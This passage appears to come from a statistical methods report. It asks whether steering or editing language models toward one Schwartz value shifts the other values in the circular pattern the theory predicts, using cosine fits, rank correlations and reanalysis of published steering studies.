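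Because of the adjustment, the correlations mainly reflect how the same person varies from one conversation to the next, which makes this finding more relevant to edits than a questionnaire study would be. But the opposition is weak. In the questionnaire data of *The psychology of romantic relationships*, openness to change correlated with conservation at −0.67, and self-transcendence with self-enhancement at −0.61. Each of these four broad scores pools many questions, which reduces noise, so single values in short chats can't be expected to correlate as strongly.

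The scoring is a bigger concern because it may have produced part of the circle itself. A language model, Gemma 3-27B-IT, was prompted to act as an assistant specialising in Schwartz's theory and rated all ten values for each conversation. On its five-point scale, 1 meant that the person showed the inverse of the value. A model applying the theory could count enthusiasm for a risky trip as evidence for stimulation and against conformity, even if the person wrote nothing about rules.

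Koo and colleagues checked the ratings by asking participants, before they saw any results, whether they showed more of a particular value toward one contact than toward another. They did not use outside readers because the chats were private and outsiders would have lacked the context to interpret them. Excluding neutral answers, participants agreed with the model about the direction 71.2% of the time. That is decent evidence that the ratings measure something real, although the questions were about the largest differences the model had found. Each question concerned only one value, so the answers can't confirm the correlations between values. Rating each value in a separate request, with only that value's definition in the prompt, would show how much of the drop from 0.26 to −0.17 remains.

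## Do the shifts follow a cosine curve around the circle?

The cosine is the strictest of the three predictions because it specifies the size of every shift as well as its sign. Fitting the curve's height and peak to the data removes much of that strictness, since a fitted curve can partly match almost any ten numbers.

### Fitting the curve

The method comes from research on how people treat one another. Psychologists in that field arrange styles such as domineering, cold and overly nurturant around a circle, then ask which styles go with, say, narcissism. They summarise the answer with a single cosine curve, a technique that *Integrating methods to optimize circumplex description and comparison of groups* credits to Gurtman and Balakrishnan (1998) and calls the structural summary method. Applied to value edits, the model is:

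shift = elevation + amplitude × cos(angle − displacement) + error

Elevation is the curve's average level, amplitude is how far its peak rises above that level, and displacement is the angle of the peak. The error is the difference between a particular value's shift and the curve at that value's angle.

Because displacement sits inside the cosine, finding it looks like a matter of trial and error. *Extending SSM*, a note on software for the method, avoids this by splitting the cosine in two:

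shift = elevation + *b* × cos(angle) + *c* × sin(angle) + error

Here *b* is amplitude × cos(displacement) and *c* is amplitude × sin(displacement). Fitting *b* and *c* is an ordinary linear regression with two predictors. The amplitude is then √(*b*² + *c*²), and the displacement is the direction from the origin to the point (*b*, *c*).

When *n* values are evenly spaced, the cosines and sines each add up to zero around the circle, and the regression reduces to sums that fit on the back of an envelope:

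- elevation = the average shift
- *b* = (2/*n*) × the sum of shift × cos(angle)
- *c* = (2/*n*) × the sum of shift × sin(angle)
- R² = (*n*/2) × amplitude² ÷ the sum of squared deviations from the average shift

R² is the share of the variation among the shifts that the curve accounts for.

In the invented power edit, power rose by 1.5 points and universalism fell by 0.9. Angles are measured from power, with achievement at +36 degrees and security at −36. The cosine sum is 3.79 and the sine sum is 1.25, so *b* is 0.76 and *c* is 0.25. The curve therefore has an amplitude of 0.80 and peaks 18 degrees from power, halfway to achievement. Its elevation is 0.07. The squared deviations add up to 4.06, and the curve accounts for 3.18 of that, so R² is 0.78.

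The peak is on the achievement side of power because every value on that side had a higher shift than the value equally far from power on the other side. Hedonism rose by 0.3, for example, while conformity fell by 0.1. But the standard error of the peak's position is about 11 degrees, so these ten numbers don't clearly distinguish a peak at 18 degrees from one at power itself.

### What random numbers would score

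An R² of 0.78 should be compared with the 0.22 that noise alone would produce on average. Ten shifts can differ from their average in nine independent ways, and the cosine and sine account for two of them. Noise spreads evenly over all nine, so the curve fits an average of 2/9 of it, or 22%.

Astronomers face the same problem when they fit sine waves to measurements of a star, and their formula carries over. For independent, normally distributed noise, Zechmeister and Kürster (2009), in *The generalised Lomb-Scargle periodogram*, give:

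P(R² exceeds *r*) = (1 − *r*)^((*n* − 3)/2)

To derive the formula, we write R² as A/(A + B), where A is the variation the curve captures and B is the rest. If the noise has a variance of 1, A follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so it exceeds any number *x* with probability e^(−*x*/2). B follows a chi-squared distribution with *n* − 3 degrees of freedom. R² exceeds *r* whenever A exceeds B × *r*/(1 − *r*), and averaging that probability over all possible values of B gives the formula. Astronomers must also correct for having tried many frequencies, but no such correction is needed here because a circle of values has only one frequency, a single cycle per lap.

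| Number of values | Average R² from noise | R² that noise exceeds 5% of the time | Chance of exceeding 0.70 | Chance of exceeding 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 19 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.007% | under 0.001% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.004% | under 0.001% |

The invented edit passes easily, since noise would beat 0.78 about once in 200 tries.

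Psychologists usually judge R² by fixed cut-offs instead. *Introduction to SSM Analysis*, the guide to a software package named circumplex, describes a fit below 0.70 as unacceptable, 0.70 to 0.80 as adequate and anything higher as good. Below 0.70, it advises interpreting only the elevation. Most instruments in that field have eight scales, and with eight scales noise exceeds 0.70 almost exactly 5% of the time. With 20 values, an R² of 0.40 would still count as unacceptable, yet noise would exceed it only about once in 77 tries. Such a result would suggest that the shifts partly follow a circular pattern but also vary a lot in ways the cosine doesn't capture.

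A high R² doesn't establish a cosine shape either. Suppose power and the two values on each side of it all rise by one point, and the other five all fall by one point. These shifts form two flat blocks with no gradual decline, but a cosine still fits them with an R² of 0.84. Ten values are too few for the overall fit to distinguish a smooth wave from two blocks, so a researcher who wants to tell them apart has to look at how far each value's shift is from the fitted curve.

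The formula also assumes that errors in different values are independent. A judge model that confuses neighbouring values breaks this assumption, because its mistakes push neighbours in the same direction. Such noise is smoother than independent noise, so it fits a cosine better than the table suggests.

### How sure is the peak?

For a long time, the structural summary method only described data. *Beyond Description in Interpersonal Construct Validation* (Zimmermann and Wright, 2017) added confidence intervals by resampling, which means drawing a new sample of participants from the original one, refitting the curve, and repeating this many times to see how much the results vary.

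Their simulations, as reported in the circumplex documentation, give reasons for caution about amplitude and peak, but showed no such problems with elevation. Estimates of amplitude are too high when the true amplitude is small, because amplitude can't be negative and so random errors don't cancel out. In one condition with 50 people, the expected estimate was about 0.15 when the true amplitude was zero, and researchers commonly read 0.15 as a marked effect. Estimates of the peak are very imprecise when the curve is nearly flat. For one such curve, the standard error was roughly 50 degrees even with 100 people. The software therefore doesn't report a confidence interval for the peak when the interval for the amplitude comes too close to zero.

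A researcher testing a single edited model has no participants to resample, but can resample the test questions or the runs. The estimated amplitude is still biased upward. If random error gives each of ten shifts a standard deviation of 0.3 points, an edit that has no effect will have an average estimated amplitude of about 0.17 points.

### The theory says where the peak belongs

The methods so far estimate the peak's position from the data. That suits Schwartz's claim about outside variables, where the value at the peak depends on the subject matter. With an edit, the researcher chooses the target value, and the circle predicts a peak only at that value.

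The matching test fixes the peak at the target and correlates the shifts with the cosine of each value's angular distance from it. With even spacing and every value included, this correlation equals √R² multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the fitted peak and the target. If the shifts from a power edit follow a perfect cosine that peaks at conformity, 72 degrees from power, R² is 1 but the correlation is only 0.31. If they peak at universalism, directly opposite power, R² is still 1 but the correlation is −1, so R² alone can't distinguish the pattern the theory predicts from its exact reverse.

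The fixed-peak test can also mislead when it includes the target value. If an edit raises its target and leaves every other value unchanged, there is no spillover, but the target has both the highest cosine and the largest shift. The correlation is then √(2/(*n* − 1)), or 0.47 for ten values. The free fit gives the same edit an R² of 0.22, no better than average noise, but puts the peak exactly on the target. A peak near the target is therefore weak evidence of spillover if the fit included the target's own shift.

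Real edits can come close to this. In the fine-tuning experiments of Nie and colleagues, Qwen3 8B's ratings of the target value fell by 2.57 points on average, while its ratings of the other values moved by 0.18. If the signs are flipped to treat the edit as a rise, and the nine other values shift in exactly the reverse of the pattern the circle predicts, shifts of those sizes would give a correlation of +0.25 with the target included and −1 without it.

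So the target has to go. In the invented power edit its removal makes little difference, as the correlation only slips from 0.84 to 0.83, because the other nine values follow the circle well on their own. With nine values left, noise exceeds a correlation of 0.58 about 5% of the time, counting only results in the predicted direction. (A correlation of 0.58 means that the cosine accounts for just a third of the variation. Fixing the peak lowers the bar because it leaves noise with less freedom to produce a good fit.)

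Leaving the target out of the fit also lets us compare its shift with the one the curve predicts. A free curve fitted to the other nine invented shifts predicts a rise of 0.54 for power, but power rose by 1.5. The spillover has the right shape but is much weaker than the direct effect.

Subtracting the average shift caused problems for the signs, but it changes only the elevation of the fitted cosine. The amplitude, peak and R² stay the same.

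### GPT-4o steered towards ten values

No published study of language models seems to have fitted a cosine curve with a free peak to the shifts from value edits. But *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) includes the full ten-by-ten table of shifts for one experiment, which is enough data to fit one.

Their test uses 520 replies to questions that people had asked chatbots, a Reddit forum or an advice columnist. About 46 people rated each reply on how similar it was to their own thoughts, and they also filled in a 21-item version of the portrait questionnaire. A reply counts towards a value if its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with how much the raters prized that value. Models then rate the same replies on the same six-point scale. A model's score for a value is its average rating of that value's replies minus its average rating of all replies.

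Han and colleagues steered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by stating in its system prompt that it valued one of the ten values and adding a one-sentence definition. Steering towards power raised achievement by 0.49 and lowered universalism by 1.10. They list eleven such pairs, six compatible and five conflicting, and conclude that the results agree with Schwartz's theory.

Each pair is a fair example, but a list of successes can't show how many of the table's 90 spillover cells don't match the prediction. For example, steering towards security raised self-direction by 0.84, more than it raised security itself, although the two are directly opposite on an evenly spaced circle. A curve has to fit all 90 cells, including this one.

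Power does very well by this standard. The next table compares its published shifts with the fitted curve, with the values evenly spaced in the order given at the start of the report.

| Value | Distance from power | Shift | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0° | +0.55 | +0.60 |
| Achievement | 36° | +0.49 | +0.47 |
| Security | 36° | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Hedonism | 72° | −0.18 | +0.11 |
| Conformity | 72° | +0.30 | +0.10 |
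| Stimulation | 108° | −0.19 | −0.33 |
| Tradition | 108° | −0.35 | −0.34 |
| Self-direction | 144° | −0.28 | −0.68 |
| Benevolence | 144° | −0.86 | −0.70 |
| Universalism | 180° | −1.10 | −0.83 |

The cosine curve fits the shifts with an R² of 0.86, which noise would exceed about once in 1,000 tries, and it peaks one degree from power, the target. Without the target, the fixed-peak correlation is 0.91. A curve fitted to the other nine values predicts a shift of +0.62 for power, close to the +0.55 that Han and colleagues measured. The target therefore moved about as far as the other values predict, unlike in the invented edit. Self-direction is furthest from the curve, having fallen much less than predicted.

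The other nine edits are less tidy:

| Target | R², free peak | Distance of peak from target | Fixed-peak correlation, target left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.26 | 48° | 0.10 |
| Stimulation | 0.34 | 40° | 0.36 |
| Hedonism | 0.72 | 16° | 0.76 |
| Achievement | 0.10 | 40° | 0.21 |
| Power | 0.86 | 1° | 0.91 |
| Security | 0.24 | 67° | 0.03 |
| Conformity | 0.32 | 21° | 0.42 |
| Tradition | 0.49 | 39° | 0.42 |
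| Benevolence | 0.29 | 49° | 0.42 |
| Universalism | 0.30 | 22° | 0.35 |

Only power and hedonism have an R² above the 5% threshold of 0.58. In ten rows of pure noise, two or more would exceed it about 9% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. Power's R² is stronger evidence, since the best of ten such rows would fit that well only about 1% of the time. Han and colleagues cite the benevolence edit as a failure because it raised benevolence by 0.11 and security by 1.08. The curve for that edit peaks between conformity and tradition.

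All ten fixed-peak correlations are positive, with an average of 0.40, which I find more persuasive than the two successes. A value that rises whatever the edit can't explain this. Security, for instance, rose in eight of the ten edits, which improves the fit for targets near security but worsens it for targets on the far side of the circle. An error in measuring the unedited model can't explain it either, since that error affects every row in the same way. The shifts seem to follow the predicted pattern, though in most edits only weakly.

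The scoring may account for some of that lean, because one reply can count towards several values. Han and colleagues found 154 cases in which a reply correlated with two values in the same direction, and in 62% of them the two values were neighbours on the circle. If power and achievement share replies, a prompt that makes GPT-4o rate those replies higher raises both scores. Scoring each value only on replies that belong to no other value would remove this overlap, but each value would have fewer replies, which would make the shifts noisier.

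### Uneven angles

The regression works for any set of angles, and so does the chance formula, because it depends only on the number of values. The short formulas no longer apply, and the elevation is no longer simply the average shift. Deciding which angles to use is the harder problem.

The documentation of circumplex says that established questionnaires about interpersonal style usually have the right order but slightly uneven gaps, and that this makes little practical difference. Schwartz's circle is less forgiving, because the position of tradition is itself in doubt. Here is the power edit again, with the same ten shifts and three defensible layouts:

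| Layout | R², free peak | Distance of peak from power | Fixed-peak correlation, target left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity next to security, then tradition, 36° steps | 0.86 | 1° | 0.91 |
| Conformity and tradition in one wedge, 40° steps | 0.75 | 11° | 0.81 |
| Tradition next to security, then conformity, 36° steps | 0.68 | 1° | 0.78 |

Han and colleagues' table lists the values in the third order. By the customary cut-offs, the fit to the same ten numbers is good, adequate or unacceptable depending on the layout. All three fits are still better than the 5% threshold for noise, so the choice of layout doesn't overturn the result for power, but it could easily overturn the result for a less clear-cut edit. A researcher who tries several layouts and reports the best one is also more likely to find a good fit in noise, which the formula doesn't allow for.

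### Cosines between steering vectors

The closest thing to a cosine test in a larger study compares the edits themselves, not their effects on answers. Abootorabi and colleagues measured how similar the steering vectors for 20 values were to one another, then correlated those similarities with the cosines of the angles between the values on the circle. This amounts to a fixed-peak test pooled over all the values.

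The best of seven steering methods gave a correlation of 0.51 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 0.33 in the version trained to follow instructions, so the cosine accounts for about 26% and 11% of the variation, respectively. For the three methods that learn a vector by optimising the model's output, or by approximating that process, the correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.13, although Abootorabi and colleagues report that these methods steered about as well as the others. A vector can evidently push a model towards a value without having anything like the predicted relation to the vectors for other values.

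## Do the shifts fall steadily with distance on the circle?

Schwartz's claim is about order, so a rank test of the shifts fits it better than a cosine, which also depends on their sizes. In *Value Priorities and Behavior* (Schwartz, 1996), ninety students at the Hebrew University chose how to divide money between themselves and an unnamed partner. Schwartz predicted that students who prized benevolence would cooperate most and those who prized power least, with the other values in between, in their order around the circle. The correlations with cooperation ran from .38 for benevolence to −.37 for power, and only hedonism (−.19) and achievement (−.18) were out of order. But security, which is next to power on the circle, correlated at only −.08. Schwartz concludes that the theory predicts only the order of the associations, and that their size depends on how relevant each value is to the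 behaviour.

### Ranking the shifts from one edit

Spearman's correlation is the ordinary (Pearson's) correlation computed on the ranks of the numbers in two lists instead of the numbers themselves. For a value edit, one list holds each value's distance from the target and the other holds its shift. The table ranks both lists for the invented power edit, with the closest value and the largest shift first, so a positive correlation supports the circle. Tied values share a rank.

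| Value | Distance from power | Rank by closeness | Shift | Rank by shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 36° | 1.5 | +0.6 | 1 |
| Security | 36° | 1.5 | +0.2 | 3 |
| Hedonism | 72° | 3.5 | +0.3 | 2 |
| Conformity | 72° | 3.5 | −0.1 | 5.5 |
| Stimulation | 108° | 5.5 | +0.1 | 4 |
| Tradition | 108° | 5.5 | −0.2 | 7 |
| Self-direction | 144° | 7.5 | −0.1 | 5.5 |
| Benevolence | 144° | 7.5 | −0.7 | 8 |
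| Universalism | 180° | 9 | −0.9 | 9 |

The two sets of ranks correlate at 0.85. This excludes power, as in the cosine test, and including it would raise the correlation to 0.89. The University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* gives a threshold of 0.60 for nine values, and random rankings reach that threshold no more than 5% of the time. Ties make the threshold approximate, but 0.85 is well above it.

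The published power edit of GPT-4o scores higher still, at 0.95. Only one pair of values is out of order. Self-direction is further from power than tradition is, but it fell slightly less (0.28 points against 0.35). The fitted cosine predicted a fall of 0.68 for self-direction. Comparing ranks barely captures that error, which makes it better suited to testing Schwartz's claim than to testing the cosine.

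### Steps, angles, cosines or groups

Researchers measure distance on the circle in several ways. Han and colleagues count steps, so that universalism and benevolence are one step apart. They found that when a reply correlated with two values in the same direction, those values were one or two steps apart in over 84% of cases, compared with 44% of all possible pairs.

On an evenly spaced circle, steps and angles are proportional, so they give the same correlation. Yeste and Rosso divide each angle by 180 degrees to get distances between 0 and 1, which doesn't change the correlation either.

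The fixed-peak test correlates the shifts with the cosines of their angular distances from the target, and it gave 0.83 for the invented edit. Correlating the shifts with the angles themselves gives 0.87. If the shifts follow the angles, they fall by the same amount with every step away from the target, whereas if they follow the cosines, they fall slowly near the target and near its opposite, and fastest a quarter of the way round. Spearman's correlation can't distinguish these patterns, because a larger angle always has a lower cosine and so both measures put the values in the same order of distance.

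The coarsest distance measures are based on Schwartz's groups of values. Abootorabi and colleagues set the distance between any two of their 20 values at 1 if both belong to the same sub-family, 2 if they share only a higher-order group, 5 if they have no clear relation and 10 if their groups are opposed.

Sorting the values into a few coarse distances can raise the correlation while predicting the order of fewer pairs. In the invented edit, suppose that achievement and hedonism count as close to power, benevolence and universalism as far away, and the other five values as in between. Spearman's correlation with these three levels is 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the full circular order. But the three levels correctly predict which value has the higher shift in 24 of the 36 pairs among the nine values, and make no prediction for the other 12. The full order makes predictions for 32 pairs.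 It is right for 28 and wrong for three, and the two shifts in the remaining pair are equal.

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) deals with the same problem in neuroscience, where researchers compare distances between patterns of brain activity with the distances a theory predicts. When some of the competing theories predict ties, the paper recommends another rank correlation, Kendall's tau-a, which is the number of correct predictions minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of all pairs, including those for which the theory predicts a tie. On this measure, the full order scores 25/36 (0.69), slightly above the groups' 24/36 (0.67).

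Nili and colleagues generally prefer rank correlation, because they see no good reason to assume a straight-line relation between predicted and measured distances. But *Representational models*, also from neuroscience, compared methods by how well they picked out the correct model of brain activity and found that rank correlation did substantially worse than Pearson's, partly because it discards the sizes of the distances. For value edits, it is easy to report both Spearman's rank correlation, which suits Schwartz's own claim, and Pearson's correlation with the cosines, which suits the stricter forecast.

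### From one edit to a whole matrix

With an edit-by-value matrix, a researcher can correlate the shifts in each row with distance and average the results, which gives every edit equal weight. The average of 0.40 for GPT-4o's ten edits was calculated this way. A researcher can also pool all the spillover cells and calculate a single correlation with distance. Strong edits then dominate a Pearson correlation, and some edits raise values in general more than others do, which blurs the pattern unless the researcher first removes these differences by two-way centring.

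Some researchers average all the cells at each distance before calculating the correlation with distance. The averages can follow the predicted order far more closely than the individual cells do. In the chat logs of Koo and colleagues, the averages for the five distances are in exactly the predicted order, but the rank correlation with distance across the 45 individual pairs was only −0.58. Correlations between neighbouring values varied widely. Tradition and conformity correlated at .61 and three other neighbouring pairs at .45 to .50, while the remaining six averaged only about .1.

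Two values can also affect each other differently when edited, even though the distance between them is the same in both directions. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards dozens of behaviours and had a judge model score 67 behaviours each time. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases, depending on the model. For example, steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

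The figure is for behaviours and may be lower for Schwartz's values. But if raising power lowered security while raising security raised power, no placement of the two on a circle could fit both results. Anyone with a full matrix can check for such asymmetry by comparing each cell with its mirror image across the diagonal.

### The Steering Geometry study

In the largest test of this kind, Abootorabi and colleagues examined whether the steering vectors for 20 values are arranged like the circle inside the model. They tested spillover separately, by checking whether steering towards one value shifts the model's answers on the other values as the circle predicts.

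Abootorabi and colleagues first assembled 26,428 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer meant to be neutral. They took 911 from ValueBench, which draws on 44 psychological questionnaires and tests. The rest come from 9,324 arguments that Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues gathered from sources such as religious texts, newspaper editorials and political discussions for *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023). Three crowdworkers had labelled each argument with the values it appeals to. Abootorabi and colleagues turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used its premise as the answer expressing the value.

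The language model Gemma 4 wrote the neutral answers for these arguments. In a manual check of 100, Abootorabi and colleagues judged 89% valid. The answers are not quite neutral, because the model was told to dispute the argument, for instance by challenging its cost, its evidence or its side effects. A vector built from such pairs may therefore partly encode agreement with a proposal, but that part should be similar for all 20 values, and subtracting the average vector removes whatever the 20 vectors share.

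The study compares seven steering methods. Four build a vector from differences in the model's activations:

- CAA averages the activations for the value answers and subtracts the average for the neutral answers.
- SAS calculates a similar difference after converting the activations into a set of features of which only a few are active at once.
- SphericalSteer rotates the activations towards the CAA direction instead of adding a vector.
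- ODESteer moves the activations in small steps along a path that a classifier associates with the value answers.

The other three methods learn from the model's output. OPT adjusts a vector until value answers become more likely and neutral answers less likely. BiPO learns one vector from preferred and rejected answers, so that adding it and subtracting it push the model in opposite directions. COLD-Steer approximates how one step of further training would change the activations. To compare the methods, Abootorabi and colleagues represent each by the average change it makes to the model's activations.

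### Are the steering vectors arranged like the circle?

Abootorabi and colleagues subtract the average vector from each of the 20 and then compare every pair of values:

- measured similarity = cosine of the angle between the two vectors
- predicted similarity = cos(18° × number of steps between the two values)
- rank correlation with theory = Spearman(measured similarity, predicted similarity)
- hierarchical correlation = Spearman(measured similarity, −group distance)

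Both correlations use all 190 pairs of the 20 values. The group distances are the 1, 2, 5 and 10 described above. Spearman's correlation uses only their order, so 1, 2, 3 and 4 would give the same result.

The table gives results for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and the version trained to follow instructions ("instruct"). The last column shows, in percentage points, how much more often the base model chose the value answer when steered towards that value.

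| Method | Rank correlation, base | Hierarchical correlation, base | Rank correlation, instruct | Gain on target, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| No steering (raw activations) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.13 | – |
| BiPO | 0.12 | 0.11 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
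| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 5.5 |

The four methods based on activation differences all score above the unsteered model, and the three that learn from output all score below it, although OPT raises the target as much as ODESteer does. This is probably because, as Abootorabi and colleagues argue, averaging activations preserves how the model already represents a value, while optimising for output can produce any direction that changes the answer. The four successes are not fully independent, because SphericalSteer starts from the CAA direction.

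For the three best methods, the circle predicts the similarities better than the groups do. Spearman's correlation tends to give higher scores to coarse groupings, so this is good evidence that the arrangement is more finely graded than the four group distances. Some other grouping could still fit better.

The correlation of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the variation in the ranks unexplained. Some of that is probably noise, and Abootorabi and colleagues don't expect a perfect match, since human questionnaire data reproduce the circle only approximately. The correlation in people's chat logs was similar, although a judge model that knew the theory had scored those chats. The published p-value for 0.51 is below 10⁻¹³, but it was calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent. All the pairs come from the same 20 vectors, and Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Statistical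 inference on representational geometries* that such pairs are not independent, so the result needs a different test.

Rank correlations also don't measure how large the differences in similarity are. In the unsteered base model, the rank correlation was 0.22, even though pairs from the same sub-family were on average only 0.0009 more similar than pairs from opposing groups. For SAS, this difference in similarity was 0.395.

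### Instruction tuning, model size and three checks

Instruction tuning lowered the rank correlation for every method and for the unsteered model. For CAA, it fell from 0.46 to 0.24. This matters because the chatbots people use are instruction-tuned. The full comparison covers only one pair of models, so it can't show whether other kinds of post-training have the same effect.

Within each family, larger models matched the circle better. With CAA, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter one. In the Gemma 3 family, it rose from 0.13 at 1 billion parameters to 0.41 at 12 billion. Size didn't predict the ranking across families. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 0.38, slightly below a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model.

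Small differences between models deserve little weight. The study reports a CAA correlation for Llama-3.1-8B of 0.37 in its comparison of models and 0.50 in its comparison of methods. That gap is more than twice the difference between the Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters.

Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis on three other sets of examples. The table shows the rank correlations for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B.

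| Method | Original | New examples | Paraphrased | More single-value examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| No steering | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The arrangement was much the same with new examples and new wording, apart from the jump for ODESteer. The three output-based methods stayed between −0.09 and 0.08 on all the new sets.

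The last column is less reassuring. Many arguments have several value labels, and if one argument counts towards both power and achievement, that alone will make the two vectors more similar. Abootorabi and colleagues therefore favoured arguments with a single label, and the SAS correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31. The unsteered model's score fell too, so they suggest that the change in the mix of examples was partly responsible. But the unsteered scores come from activations on the same examples, so shared labels would have inflated those scores as well. About half the arguments in the new set still had several labels, and using only single-label arguments might lower the correlations further.

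They also ran a 1,200-example version using Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into six foundations such as care, loyalty and purity. The methods split into the same two groups again. That theory has two broad families of foundations but no circle, so the result supports the contrast between the methods but is not evidence for the predicted fall with distance.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) also suggests that the way researchers extract a vector matters. It found a partial circle in the component shared by a model's own values and the values it is prompted to express, but not in the component that separates the two.

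### Do the other values move accordingly?

For the second question, Abootorabi and colleagues took their matrix of shifts, removed its row and column averages and summarised the spillover cells in three ways. The first is the cosine-weighted transfer score, which they call TWTM:

TWTM = (1/380) × the sum, over all spillover cells, of centred shift × cos(18° × steps from the target)

TWTM is high when neighbours gain and opposites lose, but it also depends on the strength of the steering. The same calculation for the nine spillover values of the invented power edit, without the centring, gives 0.25 points. Doubling every shift would double that to 0.51, while the correlation with the cosines would stay at 0.83. Stronger steering can therefore raise a method's TWTM without making the shifts follow the circle any more closely.

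The second measure is a Spearman correlation between the centred shifts and the group distances, with the sign reversed so that a positive result fits the theory. The third, called BMD, is the one that asks most directly whether the shifts fall steadily:

- mean transfer at distance *k* = average centred shift over all cells *k* steps from the target
- BMD = −Spearman(*k*, mean transfer at distance *k*), for *k* from 1 to 10

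BMD ignores how much the averages fall. It would be a perfect 1 if the ten averages fell by only a hundredth of a percentage point at each step, but 0.99 if they fell steeply and two adjacent averages swapped places.

On the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the methods based on activation differences had BMD scores of 0.33 to 0.83, and the output-based methods scored 0.08 to 0.20. With only ten averages to rank, the gap between 0.33 (ODESteer) and 0.20 (BiPO) isn't clear, although Abootorabi and colleagues describe it that way. Random orders of ten items give correlations with a standard deviation of 0.33, and about one in six would reach ODESteer's score. The top score of 0.83 is well above the University of York's threshold of 0.56 for ten items, so at least one method seems to produce spillover that falls with distance.

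On Llama-3.1-8B, the methods based on activation differences scored 0.43 to 0.99. A score of 0.99 is close to a perfect ranking, but 0.43 is again within the range of chance. The output-based methods had negative scores, which Abootorabi and colleagues interpret as a systematic reversal of the circle. That would require scores below about −0.56; a score of −0.3, for example, would be within the range of chance. The individual cells are also noisy, since each value had only about 20 test questions.

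The three checks on new examples, wording and labels did not cover these spillover results. The results also come from base models, so they don't show whether the shifts still fall with distance after instruction tuning, when the vectors match the circle less closely.

### Does a circular arrangement predict circular spillover?

Abootorabi and colleagues argue that vectors arranged more like the circle also produce spillover more like the circle. They tested this on 14 cases, covering the seven methods in each of two models. The vectors' rank correlation with theory predicted TWTM at 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the gain on the target. This advantage of 0.06 rose to 0.18 for the group-based measure of spillover.

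A difference of 0.06 is tiny with 14 cases, and the two predictors are hard to separate because their published values correlate at 0.82 across those cases. After allowing for the gain, the arrangement still correlates with TWTM at about 0.55, so it may well add something, but we can't tell how much from cases that share methods and models.

The methods were also less evenly matched on Llama-3.1-8B than the Qwen results suggest. CAA, SphericalSteer and SAS raised the target by 17.6 to 19.9 percentage points, while the output-based methods raised it by 6.0 to 7.5. Weaker steering could therefore explain some of the output-based methods' lower TWTM on that model. ODESteer is the fairest comparison there because it raised the target by a similar 6.6 points. Its vectors matched the circle better (0.31, against −0.05 to 0.11). Dividing each spillover score by the overall size of the shifts would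 help to separate a better pattern from stronger steering.

Studies of other behaviours have found a weaker link between the similarity of vectors and their effects. Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of five alternative measures explained 23%. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four instruction-tuned models towards seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, and found that similarity was a statistically significant but modest predictor of the effects.

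*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports a more direct test, in which removing the overlap between the steering vectors for different personality traits barely changed the model's behaviour. If that overlap were the main cause of spillover, removing it should have had a larger effect. Values may behave differently from personality traits, but we can't assume they do, so evidence about spillover has to come from the model's answers.

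## Does a map drawn from the shifts come out as the circle?

The cosine and rank tests take each value's position from the theory and check whether the shifts agree with it. Multidimensional scaling (MDS), also used in the human studies, draws a map from the shifts without using those positions, placing values that behave alike close together. The researcher then checks whether the values appear in Schwartz's order. According to *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025), Schwartz's theory and its questionnaires developed in close relationship with MDS.

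### Drawing the map

MDS compares two values using a *profile* of each, which is a list of numbers. In an edit-by-value matrix, a profile can be a column, which lists one value's shifts under every edit, or a row, which is one edit's shift vector. Correlating two columns shows whether two values rise and fall under the same edits, while correlating two rows shows whether two edits have similar effects. Maps drawn from columns and from rows can differ, so a researcher should choose between them in advance.

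The procedure for ten values is:

1. Correlate every pair of profiles, which gives 45 correlations.
2. Turn each correlation *r* into a dissimilarity, usually √(1 − *r*). This is 0 for identical patterns, 1 for unrelated ones and 1.41 for exact opposites.
3. Place ten points on a plane, either at random or in the theoretical order.
4. Calculate the *stress*, which measures how badly the distances on the map match the dissimilarities.
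5. Move the points slightly to reduce the stress, and repeat until it stops falling.

Mair, Groenen and de Leeuw (2022), in *More on Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding in R*, give the usual formula, with both sums running over all pairs of points:

stress = √[ Σ (rescaled dissimilarity − map distance)² ÷ Σ (map distance)² ]

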